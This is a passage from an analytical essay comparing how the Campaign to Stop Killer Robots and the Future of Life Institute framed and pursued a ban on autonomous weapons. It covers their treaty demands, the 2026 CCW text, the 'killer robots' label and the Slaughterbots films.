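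Russell usually preferred to appeal to governments' self-interest, but here he defended a moral principle for a practical reason. He believed the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple. The chemical weapons ban even prohibits the wartime use of irritants that many countries allow their police to use. A rule against machines that kill people is easier to understand than a rule about payloads, and violations of it would more easily cause outrage.

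The Campaign does not appear to have answered the Boston idea directly, but its policy allows no exemption based on size. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) says that a treaty must cover every weapon that uses sensor data to choose what to attack. The Campaign wrote that its concerns "arise from the automated process by which such systems function", and that process is the same in a drone of any weight. A size limit might have satisfied someone who worried only about mass destruction, but it would have abandoned the principle that mattered most to the Campaign.

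### From a total ban to prohibitions and regulations

By then the Campaign was changing its own demand, though in a different direction. In a 2017 statement to CCW members, published by Human Rights Watch (2017), it said it was concerned about weapons that would attack without any meaningful human control, and denied that it wanted to prohibit autonomous systems in civilian or military life generally.

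In 2019 the Campaign made human control a demand in its own right. In March Mary Wareham told CCW members that the Campaign preferred a treaty banning weapons that could select and attack targets without meaningful human control. She also wanted the treaty to "enshrine the principle" that states should maintain such control over the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019). In June, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), the Campaign asked for a treaty to require meaningful human control "and thereby prohibit fully autonomous weapons".

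Sauer accepted that a duty to keep control and a ban on uncontrolled weapons might amount to the same thing, but thought they approached the problem differently. Under a ban on fully autonomous weapons, lawyers would have to decide whether the aircraft that circles over a valley looking for tanks was fully autonomous. Under a duty of control, they would ask whether the commander knew what else was in the valley, how long the aircraft would stay there and whether anyone could call it back. Its use might then be lawful for ten minutes over an empty valley but not for two hours over a road full of refugees.

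In a November 2019 statement, Wareham described the unacceptable weapons as ones that select targets "on the basis of sensor processing" and do not allow meaningful human control (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Two years later, in a guide for policy makers, the Campaign asked governments to prohibit weapons that people could not meaningfully control and weapons designed to target humans, and to regulate the rest. Diplomats call this combination a two-tier approach.

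The Campaign's current definition is much broader than "fully autonomous weapons" was. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that detect a target and apply force to it in response to sensor inputs rather than an immediate human command. A person may have planned the operation and activated the weapon, but the sensors determine exactly what it hits, when and where. The weapon need not use AI. The definition can be this broad because the Campaign no longer wants to ban everything it covers.

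The Campaign now divides the weapons it wants to ban into two groups. The first is "fully autonomous weapons", a term it once used for everything it wanted to ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives as examples weapons whose area or time of operation nobody can limit, and weapons that could change their own mission, such as the type of target, without human approval. The second group is weapons that target people, even when somebody controls them. The Campaign considers these dehumanising for soldiers as well as civilians because they reduce a person to an object that a sensor recognises.

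For the weapons that remain, the Campaign has become much more specific about control. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Stop Killer Robots wrote that users should understand how a weapon works and the place where they intend to use it, and be able to limit where and how long it operates. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and after an attack, its users should be able to explain what happened. This last requirement addresses HRW's accountability gap, because commanders are easier to hold responsible for an effect that they could have predicted and can explain.

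The Campaign has given up its simple demand for a total ban and now accepts that armies may use some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* acknowledges that such weapons have existed for years in limited forms. But the present demand is stricter in one important way. Suppose a soldier switches on a gun that automatically fires at anyone who crosses a line, watches it for ten minutes and can turn it off at any moment. In 2013 an army might have argued that the gun was not fully autonomous. The Campaign's present policy would ban it even with the soldier supervising, because it targets people.

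### FLI's present demands

FLI changed in a similar way. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, called a legally binding ban "the ideal outcome for humanity" and defined the weapons by their lack of meaningful human control. Missile defences fell outside the definition because their targets are not human. But Jones recognised that the leading military powers might refuse to join, and wrote that FLI would also consider intermediate steps such as agreements on how much human control is necessary, reviews of new weapons and political declarations. Jones did not mention the size limit discussed at Tegmark's house a few months earlier.

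At that time the Campaign was less willing to accept such steps. In June 2019 it had dismissed a proposal for two more years of CCW work on a "framework", telling delegates it sounded "weak and unambitious". FLI later became more demanding too. In 2024 it criticised the United States' political declaration on military AI for not recommending that any autonomous weapons be prohibited.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) makes that criticism and recommends a two-tier treaty in nearly the same words as the Campaign. Governments would prohibit weapons that are legally or ethically unacceptable, such as those that operate without meaningful human control or target people, and would limit where and for how long armies could use the others. The guide also advises diplomats not to wait for an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, since governments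 settled the definition of cluster munitions only at the end of their negotiations. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave campaigners the same advice in London in 2013.

On its current web page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to ban weapons that target humans, weapons that are highly unpredictable and weapons beyond meaningful human control. It wants governments to regulate the rest, and says the Red Cross shares this aim. The Campaign does not list unpredictable weapons separately, but it would ban most of them anyway, because users cannot meaningfully control a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee.

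The organisations differ more in how they define the subject. FLI's web page introduces autonomous weapons as ones that use AI to identify, select and kill human targets without human intervention. If that were the legal definition, every autonomous weapon would target people and there would be nothing left to regulate. FLI's policy is clearly broader than this introduction, which seems written for the general public. Still, the introduction's emphasis on AI and human targets is closer to the 2015 letter's example of quadcopters than to the Campaign's broad category of weapons triggered by sensors.

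The two organisations now reach almost the same answers for the weapons in the table. Both would ban the swarm, even if its users could control it. Both would allow the radar-seeking munition under strict limits. They would also allow a submarine if people could restrict its targets, area and time at sea, but ban one that roamed the ocean for months and changed its own mission. The Campaign would regulate the ship's gun, while the gun was not an autonomous weapon under FLI's 2020 reasoning. The navy could keep it in either case.

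These answers depend heavily on the difference between targeting people and targeting objects. A submarine that sinks a warship may kill two hundred sailors, and this does not obviously respect their dignity more than a drone that kills one of them on land. Russell worried that with a size limit, governments would accept machines deciding whom to kill, and that worry also applies here to some extent.

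The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a more practical reason for the distinction. A warship, a tank or a military radar is a military target by its nature, and is very unlikely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren in the afternoon. It is even harder to be sure that a person is still a lawful target, because a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target humans without a serious risk of breaking the law. This reasoning does not depend on any view about the sailors' dignity, and it would justify nearly the same treaty.

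### The CCW text of 2026

The two organisations' demands are much closer to each other than either is to the text that CCW experts adopted in September 2026. Like those demands, the text combines prohibitions with rules on human control. Article 36 (2025), commenting on an earlier draft, had already welcomed a "two-tier structure" with wide support. But the weapons that the adopted text prohibits are ones that armies could not lawfully use anyway.

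The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) would bar armies from using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that causes unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. All other uses would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase replaced "meaningful human control". A government could interpret "context-appropriate" to mean very little control in some contexts. But the draft also listed practical measures that the Campaign wanted, including limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to keep every element of the draft that helped ensure meaningful human control.

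The final text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that an earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the looser wording, a sensor might count as part of a weapon just because it can help choose a target. Article 36 had the opposite worry, that "an integrated combination" might cover only weapons contained in a single physical unit. The final wording addresses this concern but makes it harder to tell which components are part of the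 weapon.

The last round of changes also removed provisions that both organisations needed. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer mentions design and development. The Campaign had wanted to ban the development of these weapons since 2013, and Russell thought a ban had to stop their manufacture. The text also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which makes it harder to say what users must know about a weapon before anyone can claim that they control it.

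Even before those changes, the draft that governments were considering in August did not ban weapons that target people, which was its most important omission. The ICRC proposed adding a ban on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It also wanted to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Its treaty would therefore ban the first weapon in the table and allow the other three under human control.

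Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) accepts the draft CCW text as a starting point for negotiations but says that anti-personnel weapons "must be prohibited". FLI also wants them prohibited. A swarm of small drones that hunts people is the one weapon that both groups have clearly wanted to ban since 2015. But under the draft, an army could still use such a swarm if its lawyers concluded that the drones could tell soldiers from civilians and that their commander had enough control over them.

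## "Killer robots", Terminators and Slaughterbots: the argument over words and images

Terms like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" mean little to people who don't follow arms control. The campaigners used careful legal language with diplomats and a blunter phrase, "killer robots", with everyone else. Stuart Russell thought the phrase gave people the wrong idea of the weapons, and in 2017 he and FLI made a film to show them more accurately.

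### Why the campaigners chose "killer robots"

The campaigners had no victims to photograph and a technology that was hard to explain, so they needed a simple message. According to Rosert and Sauer, "killer robots" simplified the problem and conveyed a threat to human existence. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had interviewed many of the campaigners, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that her conversations with them suggested the label "was always more about engaging the media".

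Journalists borrowed from science fiction films in their headlines. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* cites a 2013 *Economist* piece called "Terminator or Robocop?" and a 2014 *Wall Street Journal* blog post called "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", which alludes to the second *Terminator* film. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, did the same in a 2014 post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The robot that handed out bumper stickers at the Campaign's launch gave photographers a subject, and its friendly looks suited a coalition that did not oppose robots in general.

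The subtitle of HRW's 2012 report, *The Case against Killer Robots*, attracted attention, but the contents were sober and gave officials something specific to discuss. On the day it came out, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that HRW had made the argument against killer robots much more precise. Earlier critics had often confused autonomous weapons with drones, and their objections ranged from poor target recognition to a human right not to be killed by a machine. HRW distinguished weapons that need a person's approval for each attack, weapons that a person supervises and can stop, and weapons that operate with neither safeguard. It then concentrated on the danger to civilians, which Carpenter thought most likely to interest armies and humanitarian lawyers.

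Some people thought the title was manipulative. Shortly before the Campaign's launch, Gregory McNeal accused HRW in *Forbes* of using "scare tactics" to simplify highly complex questions.

### Russell's complaint about the Terminator

In his 2022 essay, Russell wrote that autonomous weapons were "commonly but misleadingly known" as killer robots. He blamed the media for illustrating the subject with robots from the *Terminator* films. These images, he argued, led people to think the weapons were science fiction and the danger was Skynet, the software in the films that becomes conscious, hates humans and tries to exterminate them.

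An autonomous weapon can kill without being conscious or hating anyone. The image of a malevolent machine distracts from the people who build and launch the weapon, and both the researchers and the campaigners wanted a treaty to restrain those people.

This image was a particular problem for the researchers because some of the best-known signatories of their 2015 letter had also warned about superintelligent AI. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, published that week, called Elon Musk a "noted AI doomsayer" and described the letter as a call to ban "evil robots". It then gave the correct term, "offensive autonomous weapons", but concluded that this meant killer robots anyway. The letter does not contain the phrase "killer robots".

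Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, was also struck by the films' influence. In a passage from his book quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), he wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* movies.

Rosert and Sauer called the term "killer robots" a "double-edged sword". It interests the press and the public, but its "sci-fi-feel" helps opponents of a ban dismiss the CCW talks as speculation about the future. Blinding lasers had a similar problem when they first came up at a diplomatic conference in the 1970s. Governments classed them with other future weapons, which made them seem less urgent than napalm. Campaigners did better later, when the technology was more advanced and they could talk about blindness, an injury everyone understands.

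The label "killer robots" probably made it easier for governments to stall the talks, but it was hardly the reason they stalled. Governments that wanted to keep their options open could have called the talks premature whatever the weapons were named.

### Other names for the weapons

In formal documents, the Campaign and HRW at first used the term "fully autonomous weapons", which excluded piloted drones and weapons with only some automatic functions.

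CCW members discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems", often shortened to LAWS. Governments can use this term without taking a position on a ban. Rosert and Sauer doubted that "lethal" belonged in it, because a machine that chooses its own targets raises serious questions even if it doesn't kill anyone. But Russell found the word useful because it excluded missile defences.

The 2015 letter mostly uses the term "autonomous weapons", but it switches to "AI weapons" when it discusses the arms race and the duties of the signatories' profession. "AI weapons" resembles "chemical weapons" and "biological weapons", and made the weapons seem like the product of one science, whose practitioners could refuse to supply them. But as Rosert and Sauer point out, some defensive systems have engaged targets without AI for decades.

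The researchers did not stick to their own vocabulary. A few days after the letter's release, the philosopher Jai Galliott called it "misguided" and "reckless". One of the letter's organisers replied in The Conversation with *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, which described offensive autonomous weapons as "often called 'killer robots'". Ordinary readers apparently needed the phrase to recognise the subject.

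### Experiments on wording

If the label frightens people, as McNeal assumed, then people who read "killer robots" should oppose the weapons more than people who read a neutral term. Carpenter tested this in 2013, in the survey of Americans that HRW later cited as evidence of public conscience. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 people how they felt about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read a question about robotic weapons in dry military language, and half read one about "lethal robots". In a second question, half read about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and half about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons".

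Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference to either answer. Nearly 40 percent of people were strongly opposed to the weapons, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them under either name. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". The test could have missed a small effect, since chance can produce a difference of about six percentage points between two groups of 500. But the result is good evidence that the label did not create most of the opposition. It is also evidence against the worry that the label makes people treat the subject as a joke.

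Carpenter and Kevin Young later looked at the influence of films, and described their results for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. (This seems to be a fuller analysis of the 2013 survey, so it should not count as independent confirmation.)

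People who had seen a lot of science fiction were an exception. They were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. The films did not necessarily cause their general opposition, because people who watch many such films may differ from others in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence that the films had an influence, because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the keenest fans.

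Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, varied the description of the weapons' purpose. He first asked a version of Carpenter's question with no added context, and found 48 percent opposed, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent unsure. Support was higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American troops from attack, or that they would work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to claim, as HRW had under the Martens Clause, that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

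In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only contexts that favoured the weapons, and none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also thought he had measured when people would set their principles aside rather than the principles themselves. In her own earlier survey, which asked people to explain their answers, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

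In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he and Carpenter agreed about most of this. He had wanted to know how political arguments would affect people's views, and found that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary. Carpenter was right that Horowitz's scenarios were one-sided. But a government that wants autonomous weapons will also say that they save its soldiers' lives, so his results may be a better guide to what happens once a public debate begins.

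Both surveyed only Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a more recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in the four countries responded similarly to information about the risk, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. HRW's warnings about mistaken targets, which Russell considered a strategic error, therefore concern something the public cares about.

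Together, the experiments suggest that people's beliefs about a weapon's effects matter much more than what they call it. None of them tested diplomats, the audience Rosert and Sauer were worried about.

### The first *Slaughterbots* film

Russell decided that the only way to get rid of the Terminator image was to show people a different one. He developed a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with writers and filmmakers at Space Digital, a film and digital effects company. FLI paid for the film.

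The film has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of an arms manufacturer presents a tiny quadcopter to an audience and explains how large numbers of them can kill selected people. Each carries a small shaped explosive charge, flies up to a person's head and detonates. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Accountability is a problem in the film because nobody knows who launched the weapons, whereas the accountability gap HRW describes exists even when that is known.

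The drones in this story do exactly what their users want and don't need to be conscious. They are dangerous because they are cheap and numerous, as in Russell's argument about weapons of mass destruction.

Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at a Campaign event during the first meeting of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The researchers' film would attract attention, and the Campaign had the access and experience to show it to diplomats. Not all of them were impressed, and the Russian ambassador complained there about science fiction.

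The film did much better online. It had more than two million views within about six weeks, and CNN called it the most nightmarish, dystopian film of the year. Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought the chief executive's presentation was real. He also says stills from the film gradually began to replace Terminators in news articles. But as late as 2020, Rosert and Sauer wrote that a picture of the Terminator routinely accompanied news about the weapons.

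### Scharre's criticism and the reply

Scharre thought the film was effective propaganda but a very poor argument for a ban. He published his criticism in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. The Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where he worked, posted the opening on its website as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He wrote that high production values hid the film's "leaps of logic", and that it was "very much science fiction", a reputation Russell had been trying to escape.

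Scharre did not dispute that the technology existed, but he objected to four assumptions about how people would behave, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes from the article. The film assumed that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He considered these assumptions "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful".

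He told Breaking Defense that people were already working on countermeasures and would have more reason to invest in them if the threat grew. He said that reflective tape could fool some image-recognition software and that bullets also worked "pretty well". He added that a friend had once shot down a drone in Iraq that turned out to be American.

Russell and several colleagues answered him point by point in the same magazine. Russell also repeated to Breaking Defense that a treaty could prevent mass production, even though nobody could catch everyone who built a few drones.

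This answer depends on his view that only factories could supply drones in the numbers the film shows. But Scharre's first assumption is stronger than the film needs, because governments could order large numbers of small drones for ordinary fighting, without wanting a weapon of mass destruction, and somebody else could later use them for a massacre. Russell still needs to explain why armies would lose control of so many, and why defences would not improve in the meantime. The film doesn't help with either question, because it begins with the weapons already on sale and soon shows them in the wrong hands.

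Scharre replied again in early 2018. He praised the response as thorough and wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen. He thought such disagreements had as much to do with politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as with engineering (CNAS, 2018).

Scharre's last contribution to the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), discussed two recent attacks, in which one group sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and another used three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre expected larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually with swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

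Each side could have cited the attack in Syria. The attackers built their drones without an arms factory, which supports Scharre's doubts about what a treaty could prevent. But they managed only 13, which supports Russell's claim that killing on a huge scale requires mass production.

### The 2021 sequel

FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in December 2021. The title imitates a line of computer code that would make a weapon attack anyone it recognised as human. The film shows a future in which these weapons have spread from armies to any group that wants to attack a particular person or population.

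In FLI's announcement, *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) recalled that some people had found the first film unrealistic, and replied that slaughterbots had since been used on the battlefield. Jones presumably meant the Kargu drones in Libya, which Turkey later denied were autonomous. Even if the report from Libya was right, it does not refute Scharre, who had accepted that the technology existed but doubted that terrorists would use it for mass killing.

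The sequel was closer to the humanitarian organisations' position than the first film. FLI based its proposed solution on the ICRC's recommendations, above all a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Jones asked viewers to sign an Amnesty International petition. He also announced a panel discussion in which Russell and Max Tegmark would cover the technology, Richard Moyes would speak for the Campaign, and Maya Brehm would explain the ICRC's position.

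### How the press confused the two groups

In August 2017 the heads of more than a hundred technology companies signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. BetaNews' *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* wrongly reported that the signatories had "joined forces to form" the Campaign, which was already almost five years old. The article came from another technology site, ITProPortal, so the mistake appeared in at least two places.

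Three months later, Matthew Cobb made the opposite mistake. In *The serious stuff*, Cobb (2017) recommended *Slaughterbots* to readers of the blog Why Evolution Is True and wrote that the Campaign had made it. FLI, which had paid for the film, was not a formal member of the Campaign at the time, according to Rosert and Sauer.

The Campaign's name made such mistakes easy because it also described what the researchers and the company heads were doing. A hurried journalist could read that Musk had joined a campaign to stop killer robots and conclude that he had started the organisation. Supporters also promoted the two groups together. Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots*, a page on an environmental website, presents the film, reprints the researchers' 2015 letter and asks readers to use the hashtag #bankillerrobots. It then directs them to the Campaign, with a donation link to HRW's website. Someone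 who saw the researchers' film there might well have donated to a human rights organisation without noticing that two groups were involved.

The confusion linked famous names to the Campaign, which brought it publicity it could not have bought. Rosert and Sauer noted that no celebrities were directly involved in the Campaign. But headlines about Musk gave him credit for years of work by people in small NGOs, and made it easier to see the demand for a treaty as one more of his warnings about AI.

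### The vocabulary in 2026

The Campaign has kept "killer robots" in its name, now Stop Killer Robots, but uses "autonomous weapons systems" in its policy documents. It also uses the term "digital dehumanisation", which, unlike "killer robots", draws attention to the person under attack rather than the machine. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes a 2024 warning from the Campaign that military technology can "dehumanize" targets and reduce them "to data points".

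FLI makes a similar distinction between audiences. Its newsletter, weapons database and guide for diplomats all have "autonomous weapons" in their titles, but the headline of its main web page is *Slaughterbots are here*. On that page, FLI calls slaughterbots immoral and a major threat to global security. It treats the word, which is the title of Russell's film, as a synonym for both "autonomous weapons systems" and "killer robots", a phrase Russell called misleading.

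"Slaughterbots" is at least as lurid as "killer robots", but people who know the film will picture a small drone rather than a metal skeleton. Some writers now use the word without mentioning the film. In a July 2026 article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Choussat (2026) calls the ideal drone weapon "a slaughterbot" and defines it as a small, fully autonomous weapon that can select and hunt its own targets. Diplomats in Geneva still use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

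## Protecting civilians or restraining AI: what each group wanted the ban to achieve

The Campaign wanted another treaty like those that protect people from particular weapons. FLI wanted this too, but it also hoped to prevent a military race in AI, protect the field's reputation and prepare governments to restrain more powerful AI. Similarly, calling the machines "AI weapons" instead of "killer robots" presents them as a problem for AI as well as for war.

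If every government had signed and obeyed a ban in 2015, the Campaign would have achieved everything it had asked for and would only have needed to monitor compliance. FLI would still have had most of its work to do, because companies would have kept building more capable AI for other purposes.

### One more humanitarian treaty

The organisations that lead the Campaign still introduce themselves largely by the weapons they have helped to restrict. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, HRW chairs the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions, and Amnesty International and its partners persuaded governments to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Elizabeth Minor, the Campaign's head of policy, previously worked on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. She and her colleagues got negotiators to include provisions on helping victims and repairing environmental damage, which matter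 to people a weapon has already harmed but would not slow an arms race.

The early Campaign took care not to sound hostile to AI. While CCW members were meeting in November 2017, the Future of Life Institute published a comment from ICRAC co-founder Noel Sharkey, who said the Campaign was not trying to stifle innovation in AI and robotics. He saw an "urgent need to prevent automation of the critical functions" of weapons, meaning selecting targets and using force against them. On this view, a treaty could prohibit that automation without restricting other uses of AI.

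### What else FLI wanted from a ban

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted to prevent an arms race and avoid a public backlash against their field. One of them wrote in The Conversation that almost any technology can do good or harm and that AI could help with many pressing problems, so people had to decide how to use it. A ban on autonomous weapons was one such decision.

FLI has since described the ban as a boundary for AI in general. Jones (2021), in *Why support a ban on Autonomous weapons?*, predicted that AI would soon be the most powerful technology ever created and called for "a clear red line" between acceptable and unacceptable uses, with humans keeping control over any decision to take a life. Jones presented this rule as part of using a powerful technology wisely, whereas HRW had reached it by considering the person who is killed.

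Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, connected the weapons to longer-term risks in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post for effective altruists. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many work on existential risk or give money to reduce it. Aguirre and FLI had the "strong impression" that parts of the movement doubted that autonomous weapons were important. He argued that people who wanted to avoid catastrophes from new technologies should consider giving the issue a higher priority.

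One of his arguments was that the weapons are an early test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They would test whether people could make such systems safe, give them the right values, govern them and avoid an arms race. To agree on a weapons treaty, governments have to decide how much control a person must keep over a machine, find some way to tell whether their rivals are cheating, and hold back even though they can never be quite sure that their rivals are doing the same. They would face the same problems with AGI, but a mistake could do far more harm.

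Aguirre's argument is about whether governments can learn to restrain themselves. It does not require a weapon to turn on its makers, as happens in the *Terminator* films.

A reader replied to Aguirre in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* that hard moral choices were no reason to avoid the weapons altogether. The reader argued that AGI would almost certainly have to make such choices eventually, so people had "better figure it out". The reader thought Aguirre needed to show that the weapons' designers would choose wrong answers and that the results would be less ethical than the alternatives.

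Aguirre and his critic could both call autonomous weapons a test. Aguirre wanted governments to pass it by showing restraint, while the critic wanted designers to learn how to delegate moral decisions well. HRW would reject the critic's premise, because it thinks no machine should decide to kill a person, however good its judgment is.

The groups' aims also affect which governments have to join a treaty. Humanitarian campaigners can count a treaty without the major powers as a success, because they expect stigma to influence countries that never sign. A treaty among a hundred smaller states might do much of what the Campaign wants. It would do far less to prevent a race between the United States and China, or to prepare them for an agreement on AGI. For that, both countries would have to join, or at least change their behaviour because of the treaty.

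### Sharkey, Bishop and Gubrud on superintelligence

Hawking and Musk had warned that AI might threaten humanity, and their signatures brought the 2015 letter much of its publicity. But people could support a ban without sharing their fears. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed the letter, although according to the article in The Conversation, he thought humans would be fine if robots took over, because they would become the robots' pets.

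Some opponents of autonomous weapons, including Sharkey, worried about them because they had a low opinion of AI. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports a press briefing at which he warned that autonomous robots could endanger human lives because they could not discriminate between targets. He complained that the armed forces had "a strange view of AI". ArtsJournal described him as a former believer in AI who had come to consider it "a dangerous myth" that could lead to a future of "unintelligent, unfeeling robot carers and soldiers".

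Sharkey feared that armies would trust machines too stupid for the job, while the AI safety community feared machines that might become too capable for anyone to control. Both fears are reasons to keep a person in charge of a weapon, so Sharkey and FLI could ask for the same treaty. But a breakthrough in AI ought to reassure Sharkey a little and alarm FLI. AI has become far more capable than Sharkey's remarks in 2009 suggested it would, and it is no longer reasonable to call it a myth. His narrower claim, that a machine might fail to tell a civilian from a soldier in a real war, has held up better.

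J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, took a position between the two. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he argued that Hawking was wrong to be so concerned about the "singularity", a supposed point at which machines begin to improve themselves so quickly that they far surpass people. But he agreed with Hawking that the widespread use of autonomous machines posed an existential danger. He thought AI might still be a force for good if humans stayed in the loop.

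He was blunter in TechRadar's *Don't rage against the machine*. He believed there were "extremely serious dangers – perhaps existential" in arming and deploying autonomous weapons, though he was sceptical of Hawking's concerns about the singularity and of Musk's vision of humanity "conjuring up an AI demon within 10 years".

Calling the weapons a possible threat to humanity's existence is consistent with dismissing superintelligence, because a machine does not have to outsmart people to start a war. It might only have to react badly to an enemy's machines, as ICRAC had warned in 2013. If both sides had nuclear weapons, simple software could contribute to a catastrophe.

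Sharkey, a founder of ICRAC, had called AI a myth, but not all of the committee's members shared his doubts. Mark Gubrud, who read its opening statement in Geneva in 2015, is usually credited with the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper about new technologies and international security, long before FLI existed. In 2026 he endorsed a declaration, discussed below, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

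The Campaign did not have to settle this disagreement, because its treaty would apply to weapons regardless of how intelligent they were. The Campaign's published goals do not mention superintelligence.

### Digital dehumanisation

In recent years the Campaign has also widened its aims to include uses of AI that people already encounter. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines the term as a process of reducing humans to data and then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. For a weapon, the data might be a body's heat or shape, and the decision is to fire. The definition also fits a police force that uses software to decide whom to watch.

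Isabelle Jones, who managed the Campaign's outreach, described this wider problem for it in *Digital Dehumanisation*. (She is not the Jones who wrote for FLI.) She placed autonomous weapons in a world of smart houses, facial recognition and predictive policing, where computers had a growing influence on daily life. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* adds targeted advertising and police robot dogs to the examples. The Campaign objects there that companies and governments are introducing many such technologies without considering what happens once people regard them as normal. Sharkey's assurances in 2017 had been much friendlier to civilian technology.

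Digital dehumanisation soon became central to the Campaign's work. In February 2023, 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica for the coalition's first in-person global conference since the pandemic. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) calls digital dehumanisation one of the conference's central themes. Samen's 2024 analysis of the Campaign's materials also found a shift from legal arguments to digital dehumanisation. This is a change of emphasis, because Human Rights Watch's lawyers have continued to make arguments in Geneva based on the laws of war.

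According to SGI, a Buddhist organisation on the Campaign's steering committee, the Campaign adopted this frame because it draws attention to the human cost of machines that process people as objects, and presents autonomous weapons as part of "present-day reality" rather than an "abstract, futuristic problem". Governments that called the weapons science fiction would find it harder to say the same of cameras that already recognise faces. The frame also moved the Campaign further from the AI safety community, which asks people to prepare for systems that do not yet exist.

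A writer for Stop Killer Robots described a spectrum of harm, with killer robots "at the extreme end of the line". People who campaign for workers' rights, for the environment or against state surveillance could recognise their own problem on that spectrum and come to support a weapons treaty. The writer hoped that the Campaign would in turn make its supporters aware of other digital harms. Privacy International, which investigates government surveillance, now sits on the steering committee alongside organisations that became known for campaigning against landmines.

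The frame's weakness is its breadth. A bank's software that refuses someone a loan because of a credit score also uses personal data to make a decision that hurts them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not help that person, who needs better consumer or data-protection law. Computers also reduce people to data for good reasons, for example when a hospital's software reads a scan. The Campaign's definition excludes such cases by requiring a negative effect. SGI's version omits the word "negatively", so almost any automated decision about a person would qualify.

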